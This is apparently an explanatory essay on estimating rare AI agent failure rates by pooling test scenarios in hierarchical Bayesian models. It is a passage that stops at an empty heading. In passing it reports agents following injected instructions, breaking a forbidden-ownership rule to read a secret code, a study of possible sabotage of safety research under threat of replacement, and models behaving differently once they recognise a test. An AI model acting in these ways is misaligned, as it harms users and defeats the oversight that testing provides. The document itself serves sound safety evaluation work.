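# Estimating rare agent failure rates by pooling test scenarios in hierarchical Bayesian models

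## Why rare failures are hard to measure scenario by scenario

An AI agent is a program, usually a language model with access to tools such as a browser, a file system or a payment service, that works through a task in many steps and changes things in the world as it goes. Before releasing an agent, developers put it through test situations and count how often it does serious harm, such as wiping a customer's records or sending money because of an instruction hidden in an email. Such failures are rare and could happen in many kinds of situation, so the typical result is a long table of zeros with perhaps a one or a three somewhere in it. A hierarchical Bayesian model is a statistical method that uses such a table to estimate the failure rates for all the kinds of situation together, so that evidence about each kind affects the estimates for the others.

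A scenario is one test situation, with its task, tools and starting state, and a run is one attempt by the agent at a scenario. Scenarios of the same kind, such as refund requests with a forged receipt, form a family. An incident is a run in which the agent takes the harmful action that the testers are counting, and a family's failure rate is the probability that a run in it ends in an incident. Testers can't observe that probability directly. An agent may behave differently on two attempts at the same scenario, even when the model's sampling temperature is zero. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) cites replays of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in which the score varied by 2 to 6 points depending on the run.

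Testers sort scenarios into families because failure rates can differ greatly between them. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compared ordinary tasks with versions of the same tasks that contained a hazard, and averaged the results over 16 models. Agents followed an injected instruction in 11.1% of the runs that contained one and in 0.0% of the ordinary runs. They wrote across a forbidden boundary in 24.5% of the runs with that hazard and in 0.5% of the runs without it. The overall failure rate in such a test therefore depends mostly on how many hazardous runs the testers include.

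But every extra family divides the budget further. Agent runs cost time and money, and good scenarios are slow to write. Suppose that a developer can afford 1,000 runs and spreads them evenly over 20 families, 50 runs in each. Three possible outcomes of this invented test are worth comparing:

- **Outcome A:** three incidents, all in one family.
- **Outcome B:** three incidents, one in each of three families.
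- **Outcome C:** no incidents at all.

In outcome A, 19 of the 20 families have zero incidents in their 50 runs. In outcome B, 17 do, and in outcome C, all 20 do. So in every outcome, the developer mostly has to interpret families with no incidents.

### What 50 clean runs rule out

If a family has failure rate $p$ and its runs are independent, the probability that all $n$ runs pass is $(1-p)^n$. In 50 runs, a family with a 1% failure rate has no failures about 61% of the time, and one with a 0.1% rate has none about 95% of the time, so 50 passes are only weak evidence that the rate is 0.1% rather than 1%.

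To get an upper bound, look for the rate at which a clean result would be just barely surprising. By the usual convention that means a probability of 5%:

$$0.05 = (1-p)^n, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

With $n = 50$ this gives $p = 5.8\%$. A higher rate would produce a clean family less than 5% of the time, but lower rates can't be ruled out by that standard. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, and $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$, so the bound is roughly $3/n$ (6% here), an approximation known as the "rule of three".

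James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand brought the rule to doctors' attention in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) revisit that article's main example in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. An established contrast agent for X-rays causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients given a new agent reacts. The bound for the new agent is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the risk of the old one, so 167 patients without a reaction are too few to show that the new agent is no worse. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the same rule, for series of more than 30 patients, to surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero.

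The consequences for testing agents are easy to see in *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), which put robot skills through an exam of 100 episodes and failed any skill with a single safety abort. A skill that really aborts 1% of the time passes that rule with probability 37%, and one that aborts 2% of the time still passes with probability 13%. When the researchers re-ran four borderline campaigns on 300 fresh layouts each, the abort rates separated into roughly zero, about 1%, and 3–4%. One of the exam's earlier verdicts had probably been bad luck. (The paper puts the bound for zero aborts in 100 at 3.6%, where the formula above gives 3.0%, because it uses a two-sided interval and so allows only 2.5% for the upper end. The two-sided figure for 50 clean runs is 7.1%.)

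Tighter bounds require many more runs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a test must require 299 clean trials to have less than a 5% chance of passing a system with a 1% harm rate. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark that measures the damage agents do when they operate networks, plans for a few hundred runs in every cell of its design. At 299 runs per family, 20 families would need 5,980 runs, all of them clean. Lowering each family's bound to 0.1% would take nearly 60,000. Reducing the confidence level to 90% helps only a little. At that level, *CORE-RL* (2026) needs about 45 clean episodes to certify a failure rate below 5%, and 50 clean runs still give a bound of 4.5%.

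All of these figures assume that the runs are independent, which is optimistic. If the 50 runs were ten attempts at each of five scenarios, and the agent always did the same thing in the same scenario, the developer would have only five independent observations, and the bound would be 45%.

### One family in Bayesian terms

The bound above is based on how surprising the data would be at each possible rate. A Bayesian analysis instead computes how probable each rate is, given the data. It starts from a **prior**, a distribution that describes what we believe about $p$ before the test. The **likelihood** is the probability of the observed result at each value of $p$, which for 50 clean runs is $(1-p)^{50}$. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the total probability is one, gives the **posterior**, the distribution of belief after the test. A 95% **credible interval**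 contains 95% of the posterior probability. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) explains how this differs from a 95% confidence interval, which guarantees that if we repeated the whole test many times, 95% of the intervals computed that way would contain the true rate.

A convenient prior for a rate is the beta distribution, written Beta($a$, $b$), which can be read as an earlier test with $a$ incidents in $a+b$ runs. After $r$ incidents in $n$ new runs, the posterior is Beta($a+r$, $b+n-r$). The prior Beta(1, 1) makes every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. Fifty clean runs turn it into Beta(1, 51), which has a mean of 1.9% and 95% of its probability below 5.7%, close to the rule-of-three answer. From the same prior, the failing family of outcome A, with three incidents in 50 runs, gets Beta(4, 48), which has a mean of 7.7% and a 95% credible interval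 from 2.2% to 16.2%.

With no incidents in the data, the upper limit depends heavily on the choice of prior. Replacing the flat prior with Beta(0.5, 0.5), an equally standard way of expressing ignorance, lowers the upper limit for the clean family from 5.7% to about 3.75%. Winkler and colleagues found the same sensitivity in the contrast-agent data, and pointed out that both priors put half of their probability on rates above 50%, which no radiologist would believe. When they used a prior centred on the old agent's known risk, the upper limit after 167 clean patients fell from 1.8% to 0.11%. Most of that improvement came from the prior, so it depends on the judgment that the new agent resembles the old one. The developer with 20 families may have no old agent to base a prior on, but a hierarchical model estimates the prior from the other 19 families.

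### Why the usual error bars fail

Many published evaluations report a plus-or-minus figure that comes from neither of these methods. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended standard errors from the Central Limit Theorem, the result that averages of many independent observations follow an approximately normal, bell-shaped distribution. For an observed proportion $\hat p$ in $n$ trials the 95% interval is

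$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}.$$

Miller's advice improved on reporting bare scores, and the software library *evalci* (2026) now packages it for everyday use, including his correction for related questions, which can more than triple the standard error. But Miller stated that the number of questions must be large, and his examples were accuracy scores between about 60% and 90%. The formula stops working near zero. When $\hat p = 0$, the interval is zero plus or minus zero, which implies certainty that the agent never fails. The family from the earlier example, with a true failure rate of 1%, would show no failures in 61% of repeated tests, and in each of those its error bar would have no width and would exclude the true rate.

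Bowyer and colleagues tested these intervals by simulation. They drew true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1, generated thousands of small datasets, and checked how often each kind of interval contained the true value. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% normal-approximation interval contained it 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. These figures average over all accuracies, most of them far from 0 or 1, so they understate the problem for rare incidents. The researchers also report that with 50 runs, the interval includes impossible negative rates when the observed rate is below 7.1%. The failing family in outcome A is below that threshold. The normal approximation gives it an interval of −0.6% to 12.6%, while the exact Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the binomial distribution directly, is 1.3% to 16.5%.

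For rare events, the number of incidents matters more than the number of runs, so the normal formula can give a poor error bar even with 1,000 runs, although the full title of the Bowyer paper warns only about evaluations with fewer than a few hundred datapoints. Three incidents in 1,000 runs give a range of −0.04% to 0.64% by the normal formula and 0.06% to 0.87% by the exact one. The normal formula's range includes impossible negative rates and leaves out the upper part of the exact range, which is the part a safety decision depends on.

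The bootstrap, which resamples the observed runs to see how much the average varies, has the same weakness, since resampling cannot produce an event that is missing from the data. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026) reports an example in which an event with a theoretical probability of 1 in 70 did not occur in 256 trials. The bootstrap band therefore excluded the true rate of 1.43%, while the Wilson interval, a better approximation for proportions, reached up to 1.48% and included it. A Wilson interval, an exact interval or a Bayesian posterior can all give honest error bars for a single family, but the interval for 50 clean runs will still be wide.

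### Two extremes, and partial pooling

The developer can get narrower intervals by combining families. **Complete pooling** assumes one failure rate for all 20 families and treats the test as a single batch of 1,000 runs. **No pooling** estimates each family's rate from only its own 50 runs. The exact intervals follow.

| | Complete pooling | No pooling, families with incidents | No pooling, clean families |
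|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome A | 0.3% (0.06% to 0.87%) | one family at 6% (1.3% to 16.5%) | 19 families, each at most 5.8% |
| Outcome B | 0.3% (0.06% to 0.87%) | three families at 2% (0.05% to 10.6%) | 17 families, each at most 5.8% |

Complete pooling gives the same answer for A and B because it uses only the total number of incidents, even though the two outcomes are very different evidence. If every family had the same rate, three incidents would land in three different families 86% of the time, as in outcome B, and all in one family about once in 420 tests, as in outcome A. Outcome A is therefore a strong sign that one family is worse than the rest, and the pooled estimate of 0.3% is below the lower end of that family's own interval. That estimate would badly mislead a customer who uses the agent mostly for that kind of task.

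No pooling preserves the failing family's result but wastes most of the other information in the test. In outcome A, each clean family keeps an upper bound of 5.8%, as though the developer had tested it alone. Any one of those 19 families might have a rate that high, but they cannot all be near it, since the chance of 19 clean results would then be $0.05^{19}$, or about 2 in $10^{25}$. Together, the clean families are strong evidence that rates in this test are mostly low, which separate estimates ignore. Separate estimates also vary too much by chance. In outcome B, no pooling puts three families at 2% and seventeen at zero, though a common rate of 0.3% would typically produce an incident in two or three families by luck alone. A developer who spent the next month repairing those three could well be responding to a chance difference.

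Hierarchical models use **partial pooling** as a compromise. Each family has its own failure rate, but the model treats these rates as draws from a common **population distribution**, which it estimates from all the families at once. This distribution then serves as the prior for each family's rate. If a family has a lot of data, its estimate stays close to its observed failure rate. If it has little data, its estimate moves towards the average, which statisticians call **shrinkage**.

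The method is routine wherever there are many similar units and few failures in each. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) applies it to about a hundred models of hard disk, whose failure rates differ by more than a factor of ten. A disk model with two failures where the fleet average predicts one gets an estimate of 1.43 times the average, compared with the raw 2.0. With 200 failures where the average predicts 100, the estimate is 1.99 times the average. These estimates forecast failures in later years, which had not been used in the fitting, far better than complete pooling did. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) recommends a model of this kind for machine-learning benchmarks, partly because it makes scores more stable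 for tasks with few test items. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) uses a shared prior for agent failures across subdomains, so that estimates for subdomains with few tests can draw on data from the others.

In outcome A, partial pooling puts the failing family's estimated failure rate somewhere between 0.3% and 6%, and the clean families' rates somewhere between zero and 0.3%. The exact estimates depend on the **heterogeneity**, which is how much the true rates differ from family to family. The model also has to estimate the heterogeneity, from only three incidents.

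## Deciding what to estimate and which scenarios to pool

Before fitting a hierarchical model, the developer has to choose which failure rate matters for the decision at hand. Let $p_j$ be the true failure rate in family $j$, and suppose outcome A matches the truth, so that the agent fails in 6% of runs in one family and never fails in the other 19. The agent then has at least four failure rates.

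| Quantity | Definition | Value in the example | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the tested families | $\frac{1}{20}\sum_j p_j$ | 0.3% | Is the new version of the agent safer than the old one on this suite? |
| Rate in a new family of the same sort | $p_{\text{new}}$, one draw from the population distribution | 0% with probability 95%, 6% with probability 5% | Can the agent take on a kind of task that nobody has tested? |
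| Average under the deployment mix | $\sum_j w_j p_j$, where $w_j$ is the share of real use in family $j$ | 3% if half of all use is in the failing family | Should the developer release the agent, and how many incidents would follow? |
| Rate in the worst family | $\max_j p_j$ | 6% | Should some kind of task require human approval? |

The average over the tested families is the easiest to estimate, but its weights reflect only how the testers divided up the suite. Averaging over runs instead gives more weight to families with more runs. *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* (2026) reports both kinds of average for six language models on MMLU, an exam benchmark with 14,042 questions in many subjects. Neither average measures how often users meet a failure, which requires weights based on use. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence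 of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views, rather than of posts, that go to forbidden content, because some posts get far more views than others.

The failure rate in a new family is described by a distribution, and an average can completely hide how widely that distribution is spread. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, 2009) shows this for meta-analysis, the statistical combination of separate studies. Each study has its own true effect, much as each family has its own failure rate. The paper compares eight medical trials that showed no heterogeneity with an artificial set of 80 studies whose results varied widely. The estimated mean and its standard error were identical in the two sets, so a doctor who saw only those two figures would not know that the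 next study in the artificial set could easily show an effect in the opposite direction.

Extra runs also do much less for this kind of prediction than for the tested average. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive a formula for the uncertainty that applies to each level of a test suite. For $M$ families with $N$ runs each, the variance of the observed average, as an estimate for the whole population of such families, is

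$$\frac{v}{M} + \frac{q}{MN},$$

where $v$ is the variance of the true rates between families and $q$ is the average of $p_j(1-p_j)$. In the example, going from 50 to 500 runs per family lowers the standard error only from 0.34% to 0.30%, because the first term does not depend on $N$. If the developer cares only about these 20 families, the first term drops out, and the same extra runs lower the standard error from 0.17% to 0.05%. So ten times the budget is well spent on comparing two versions of the agent, and mostly wasted on predicting how it will do in families like these. For that purpose the developer needs more families.

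The highest observed rate is a poor estimate of the worst family's true rate. It may be high only by luck, as in outcome B, and in outcome C it is zero.

### When families can share evidence

The usual justification for partial pooling is that the families are **exchangeable**, which means that the tester doesn't know before the test which of them have the higher rates. Higgins and colleagues define this formally as a joint prior distribution of the rates that stays the same however we reorder the families. Exchangeable families can still have very different rates. Under broad conditions, exchangeability lets us treat the rates as independent draws from a common distribution, as a hierarchical model does.

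Exchangeability is a reasonable assumption for, say, 20 families of routine file edits, in spreadsheets, slide decks, web pages, configuration files and so on, where an incident means overwriting something the user asked to keep. A tester might well suspect that the incident rates differ between families, but would have little reason to predict that one family's rate is higher than another's.

Ten of those families could instead be scenarios built to tempt the agent. Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 security tasks of this kind for *ScopeBench*. In one, an agent with an ordinary helpdesk account must find a code in a ticket that the account can't open. The agent can read the code only by changing who owns the ticket, which the instructions forbid. The estimated share of runs with a violation ranged from 13% to 66% across eight models. The researchers regard these figures as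 an upper bound on how often the agents would commit violations if a permitted route existed. Anyone would expect more violations from such families before the first run, so they are not exchangeable with file edits.

Pooling routine and tempting families distorts the estimates for both. If the ten routine families fail in 0.1% of runs and the ten tempting ones in 10%, the average is about 5%, which describes neither kind. The model pulls the estimates for the routine families up towards that average and those for the tempting families down. It also predicts an appreciable chance that a new routine family will have a failure rate near 10%.

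Developers have to decide which scenario families to pool before they see the results. If a developer removes the failing family in outcome A because it failed, 19 families without failures remain, and the estimate is reassuring only because of the removal. If that family was the only one with access to a payment tool, the developer had a good reason to treat it separately, but should have done so before the test.

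Testers choose scenarios by hand, often writing the next one because the last one exposed a weakness. A common objection is that the scenarios therefore aren't a sample from any population, and that a "population distribution" of their rates is a fiction. Milletarì and Kundu warn that their own variance formula may not suit deliberately selected tasks. Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that researchers design medical studies in the light of earlier ones, and they call it a misinterpretation to treat the studies as a random sample. They argue that exchangeability describes what the analyst knows, so it requires no sampling mechanism.

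I think that answer is enough for estimating the rates of the 20 tested families, since the developer only needs to be unable to rank them. It is much weaker support for predicting the rate in a new family, because the prediction covers only families that the developer could not have told apart from the tested ones. Tasks that customers bring will often look quite different from tasks written to find failures.

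A developer who can rank some families can still pool scenarios. The model can give routine and tempting families different averages and assume exchangeability only for how far each family departs from the average of its kind. Statisticians call this partial exchangeability, and models with scenario features implement it. This is a weaker assumption than full exchangeability, but the testers must have recorded the features.

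A study by the UK AI Security Institute has a design well suited to this. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 would sabotage safety research while working as assistants in an AI company. They built each scenario by choosing a setting for four factors:

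- the goal of the research, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself, or better at mathematics
- the activity, such as generating training data or summarising experiments
- whether the model under study is the tested model itself, which would then face being changed or replaced
- whether the agent works alone or with a user

They reported most results for five sets of scenarios. One set combines safety-related goals with the threat of replacement, and the others remove the threat, substitute ordinary research goals, or reduce the pressure to misbehave. An analyst can therefore check whether a factor matters before pooling across it. Two models often refused to help. Their refusals depended mainly on the goal of the research, and removing the threat of replacement made no difference overall. Those results would support pooling refusals across the threat settings but not across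 the goals. They don't show how to pool sabotage, because the researchers confirmed no cases.

### Drawing families and counting what is in them

Family boundaries affect the answer even when the agent and the runs stay the same. If the developer had merged the failing family of outcome A with four clean ones, the merged family would have three incidents in 250 runs, and the worst observed rate would drop from 6% to 1.2%. The equally weighted average over families would drop from 0.3% to 0.075%. Splitting a clean family of 50 runs into two halves of 25 would raise the upper bound from 5.8% for the whole family to 11.3% for each half, when each is analyzed on its own.

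Splitting scenarios into smaller families makes each family's estimate less precise. Partial pooling restores some of that precision, but it can't recover a difference that a broad family has averaged away. When in doubt, testers should split along lines that could plausibly change the failure rate, such as which tool the agent uses, how the harmful instruction reaches it, or whether it can undo the action.

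Each family has further levels. A scenario may have several prompt variants that word the same task differently, and the agent runs each variant several times. Runs of the same scenario tend to end the same way, so they provide less information than the same number of independent runs. In ScopeBench, each model attempted 30 tasks under two wordings of the rule, three times each, giving 180 runs in which a rule applied. Claude Opus 4.8 broke the rule in 30% of them. If the 180 runs were independent, the 95% interval would be roughly 23% to 37%. ScopeBench instead resamples whole tasks, which gives an interval of 18% to 43%, about as wide as 54 independent runs would give.

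Milletarì and Kundu show the same effect in a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each. Treating all 400 runs as separate tasks gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, but the correct standard error for the population of tasks is 7.3 points. Adding more runs of the same tasks shrinks the incorrect standard error further but barely changes the correct one.

When no run fails, a rough correction divides the total number of runs by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of runs per scenario and $\rho$ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. With ten runs at each of five scenarios and a correlation of 0.5, the 50 clean runs count as about nine independent runs, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 5.8% to about 28%.

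With so few incidents, checking which scenario each one came from is worthwhile. Suppose the failing family in outcome A has five scenarios with ten runs each. If all three incidents come from one scenario, the agent failed in 30% of the runs there and in none elsewhere, and the family's observed rate would have been zero instead of 6% if the testers had not happened to write that scenario. If the incidents come from three different scenarios, the weakness is probably common to the family.

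Near-copies can also connect families. If the three failing families in outcome B all used the same poisoned email, the developer may have found one weakness three times. Such overlap is easy to create by accident. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a benchmark for organising scattered information, has 150 tasks from three public sources, and every task in one of its families uses the same three parent issues. *InfoOrgBench* warns that its tasks are not independent samples.

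Even a single run can need a counting rule, because it may contain several branches with different endings. In the UK AISI tests, another language model played the user and the tools, and it could rewind the conversation and try again, often because the agent had refused or had remarked that this looked like a test. Souly and colleagues measured each outcome on the last branch, on any branch, and as an average over branches. If a developer counts an incident when it occurs on any branch, they will find more incidents when the tester rewinds more often. Counting every branch as a separate run would overstate the sample size, since the branches share a beginning.

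Testers don't always know which of their prompts are near-copies. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, find them with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Their method treats the number of clusters of similar prompts as unknown, with a broad prior centred on about half the number of prompts. For each possible number, it merges the most similar prompts until that many clusters remain. All prompts in a cluster share one success rate, with a flat Beta(1, 1) prior. The method weights each number of clusters by how well it accounts for the observed results. The overall rate is an average in which every cluster counts equally, so ten versions of one prompt can count as one.

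The researchers first measured clustering in 15 benchmarks, or parts of them, and found Hopkins statistics from 0.61 to 0.90, where values near 0.5 indicate randomly scattered points and values near 1 indicate tight clusters. They then ran four sets of attacks from Garak, a security-testing tool, on two small language models, 25 times per prompt. The new method reduced prediction error by 4% to 73%. Treating all prompts as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. It could also distort comparisons between the models. In one set of attacks, the plain averages were 31% and 21%, while the clustered estimates were 26% and 24%.

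For rare agent failures, I would use this method to find near-copies but not to estimate the rates. It gives each cluster its own flat prior, so data from one cluster does not inform the estimate for another. If the 20 families of outcome C were the clusters, the estimated rate would be 1.9% for each family and for the agent overall, whereas complete pooling of 1,000 independent clean runs gives an upper bound of 0.3%. Similar wording is also only a partial guide to similar risk, because two scenarios with identical prompts can have different starting states, such as with or without a backup of the files.

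### Grader error

The incident counts usually come from a grader, often another language model that reads the record of a run and decides whether the agent did harm. Suppose that the grader catches a share $c$ of the real incidents and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the harmless runs. Dobi and colleagues give the measured rate as

$$p_{\text{measured}} = c\,p + f(1-p).$$

If the true rate is 0.1% and the grader catches every incident but has a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the measured rate is 0.1% + 0.4995%, or about 0.6%. In 1,000 runs, the developer should expect one real incident and about five false ones. If the grader caught only 90% of incidents, the measured rate would still be 0.59%. When failures are rare, false positives inflate the measured rate far more than missed incidents lower it, and Dobi and colleagues prioritize keeping false positives down when they write their grading prompts.

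A hierarchical model can't remove this error by itself. The false incidents scatter across the families and look like outcome B. They also hide differences between families. Two families with true rates of 0.05% and 0.3% would have measured rates of about 0.55% and 0.8%, so a sixfold difference would shrink to about 1.5-fold. More runs would only narrow the model's uncertainty around these inflated rates.

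One can solve the equation for the true rate, which gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

$$p = \frac{p_{\text{measured}} - f}{c - f}.$$

The correction works poorly at low rates. With three flags in 1,000 runs and a false-positive rate $f$ of 0.5%, the corrected rate is −0.2%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the grader is weak, because the denominator is then close to zero. The developer also has to know $f$ very precisely. The rule of three applies to graders as well as to agents, so a grader that passes 299 harmless runs with no false flags could still have a false-positive rate of 1%, ten times the failure rate being estimated. Showing that $f$ is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 harmless runs.

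Having a person read every flagged run takes much less work, since there will be only a handful. In the UK AISI case study, the grader flagged a small share of runs for sabotage. The researchers reviewed a subset by hand and found only false positives, mostly cases where the agent had a reasonable justification for a poor choice. They don't report the number of runs for each scenario, so a reader can't calculate an upper bound on the sabotage rate for any family.

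Reading only the flagged runs can't reveal incidents that the grader missed. In ScopeBench, an automatic check for the secret code proved 227 violations, and a language-model judge identified 331 more in runs that the check had not caught. An expert then audited 50 runs that the judge had flagged, of which 36 contained real violations, and 50 that it had not flagged, of which none did. Finding no missed violations in 50 runs is a good result for a test in which violations are common. But it is again consistent with misses in up to 5.8% of the unflagged runs, which would be far too many if the agent failed once in a thousand.

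A grader with low sensitivity can make outcome C almost meaningless. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge for agents that carry out customer transactions. The judge recognised only about 18% to 22% of the known failure patterns and flagged nothing on one dataset. The paper concludes that, without independent human labels, a rate of zero from such a judge does not limit how high the true rate could be. If human labels showed that a grader catches 20% of incidents, the upper bound from 1,000 runs with no flagged incidents would be 1.5% instead of 0.3%.

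Grader error can also differ between agents, which distorts comparisons. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, measured how often several fine-tuned versions of a model would take an action that kills a person in a simulated scenario. They replaced an earlier grader, based on GPT-4.1, that had flagged about twice as many cases as it should have, with an excess that differed between versions. A correction worked out on one agent may therefore not hold for another. They also found that a gap of 8.3 percentage points between two versions shrank to 0.2 points when they tested both in the same session. Their software reports no rate if any call to the grader fails, which is a useful precaution because counting a missing grade as a pass would add false zeros to the table.

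### Evaluation awareness

The counts can mislead even when the grader is right about every run, because the agent may behave differently under test. A model that recognises a test may be more careful than it would be with a real customer. Suppose it recognises the test in a share $a$ of runs and never does harm in those. If its failure rate in real use is $p$, the test measures $(1-a)p$. The true rate is 1.2 times the measured one when $a$ is 17%, but 20 times when $a$ is 95%. If the model always recognises the test, every scenario family will show no failures, whatever the agent does in real use.

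Pooling corrects errors that differ from family to family, so it doesn't correct a bias that lowers every family's measured rate by the same factor. Such a bias also lowers the average, and the model then shrinks each estimate towards an average that is too low. The bias wouldn't be visible in the table of counts, and testing more families in the same way would narrow the interval around an estimate that is still too low.

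To gauge how serious this problem was in their tests, Souly and colleagues counted how often the agents mentioned, unprompted, that they might be in a test. Across all the scenarios, the pre-release Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it, and Sonnet 4.5 in 26.5% and 36.3%. These figures can't simply replace $a$ in the formula, because a model may mention the possibility and still act as though the task were real, or it may notice and write nothing. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers could not see its reasoning.

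They also asked the models directly to tell simulated records from real ones. The real records came from their own staff's work with Claude Code, a coding agent, and they re-ran the same kinds of task in the simulated setting. Shown one record of each kind, the best model identified the simulation 62% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The models recognised the sabotage scenarios more easily and often gave the high stakes as the reason. The researchers argue that this kind of suspicion is harmless if real use includes the same tasks, since the model would be suspicious there too. That is fair, but it depends on whether and how often such tasks occur in real use, which nobody has yet observed.

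Awareness also varied between sets of scenarios, and was lower for ordinary research goals than for safety-related ones. In a pooled model, a family in which the agent easily recognises the test may look safer than it is and so pull down the estimated failure rates of the others. The bias could also go the other way. Caldwell and colleagues point out that their tasks resemble a hacking contest, in which an agent might break rules that it would respect with a real client.

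The developer therefore has to state an assumption about awareness separately from the pooled estimate and show how the result changes with it. If the agent might be ten times as likely to fail in real use as under test, the 0.3% bound from outcome C becomes 3%, and more clean runs of the same suite are not evidence against that factor.

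## Fitting the pooled model step by step

The two standard hierarchical models treat a family's incident count as binomial but assume different shapes for the population distribution of failure rates.

### The beta-binomial model

Suppose the agent has $y_j$ incidents in $n_j$ runs of family $j$. The beta-binomial model is

$$y_j \sim \text{Binomial}(n_j, p_j), \qquad p_j \sim \text{Beta}\big(ms,\ (1-m)s\big),$$

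where $\sim$ means "has the distribution". As before, $p_j$ is the family's failure rate. The beta distribution on the right is the population distribution, with mean $m$ and **prior strength** $s$. It counts for as much as an earlier test of $s$ runs with $ms$ incidents. The variance of the rates is $m(1-m)/(s+1)$, so a small $s$ means that families differ greatly.

By the same updating rule as for a single family, the posterior for $p_j$ is Beta($ms+y_j$, $(1-m)s+n_j-y_j$). Its mean is

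$$\frac{ms+y_j}{s+n_j} \;=\; \frac{s}{s+n_j}\,m \;+\; \frac{n_j}{s+n_j}\cdot\frac{y_j}{n_j}.$$

The estimate is therefore a weighted average of the common mean and the family's observed rate. The weight on the common mean, $s/(s+n_j)$, measures the shrinkage. With $s=50$, this weight is one half for a family with 50 runs and one tenth for a family with 450.

Milletarì and Kundu's split of variance gives the same weight. In the beta model, the average binomial variance $q$ of a single run is $s$ times the variance $v$ between families. The share of the variance in observed rates that comes from real differences between families is $v/(v+q/n)$, which equals $n/(n+s)$, the weight on the family's own data.

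In outcome A, the average failure rate is 0.3%. Holding $m$ at that value gives these estimates:

| Prior strength $s$ | Weight on the common mean | Family with three incidents | Each clean family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9% | 5.5% | 0.03% |
| 50 | 50% | 3.2% | 0.15% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 0.57% | 0.29% |

All three rows have the same average over the 20 families, 0.3%, because shrinkage here only moves risk between families. But a developer deciding whether the failing family needs human approval would draw very different conclusions from the first and last rows.

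With $s=50$, the 95% credible interval for the failing family's failure rate runs from about 0.7% to 7.3%, compared with 2.2% to 16.2% under the flat prior for a single family.

The first row still involves pooling, although its estimates are close to the observed rates of 6% and zero. The estimates for the clean families depend on the assumption that the average rate is 0.3%. If the average is that low and the families differ greatly, most families must have rates near zero. A small $s$ therefore raises the estimated failure rate for the failing family and lowers it for the clean ones.

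### The logistic-normal model

The other standard model describes the spread of the rates on the log-odds scale:

$$y_j \sim \text{Binomial}(n_j, p_j), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p_j) \sim \text{Normal}(\mu, \tau).$$

The logit of a rate $p$ is $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, the logarithm of its odds. It can take any real value, so a normal distribution can model it without producing rates below 0 or above 1. $\mu$ is the average of the families' log-odds of failure, and $\tau$ is their standard deviation. If $\tau=0$, all families have the same rate. If $\tau=1$, a family one standard deviation above the average has 2.7 times the odds of failure of an average family.

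This model has no exact formula for shrinkage, but an approximation shows how it behaves. A family's runs carry about $n_jp_j(1-p_j)$ units of information about its log-odds, so the weight on its own data is roughly

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\dfrac{1}{n_jp_j(1-p_j)}}.$$

For rare failures, $n_jp_j(1-p_j)$ is almost equal to the expected number of incidents. With 50 runs, it is 0.15 at a failure rate of 0.3% and 2.8 at a rate of 6%. If $\tau=1.5$, the weights on the family's own result are about 25% and 86%. The family's own result therefore gets more weight when its failure rate is high, whereas the beta-binomial weight depends only on $s$ and the number of runs. The approximation can't give an estimate for a family with no observed incidents, because its observed log-odds are minus infinity, so the fit has to use the binomial likelihood instead.

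The two models make very different assumptions about rates close to zero. When $ms$ is below 1, as in all but the last row of the table, the beta density rises without limit as the rate approaches zero. With $m=0.3\%$ and $s=50$, about a third of families in the beta model fail less than once in 100,000 runs. In a logistic-normal model with the same mean and variance, which has $\tau$ of about 1.5, only about one family in 1,000 does. The median rate is 0.012% in the beta model and 0.1% in the logistic-normal model.

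Fifty runs per family are too few to distinguish between these two descriptions. For outcome A, the logistic-normal version gives 3.1% for the failing family and 0.19% for each clean one, close to the beta-binomial estimates of 3.2% and 0.15%. The choice matters more when a developer wants to claim that a family has practically no risk, because using the beta distribution means assuming that many such families exist.

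The beta-binomial model is easier to compute and explain, but the logistic-normal model is easier to extend because an analyst can add terms for scenario features or the agent's version.

### Estimating the prior strength

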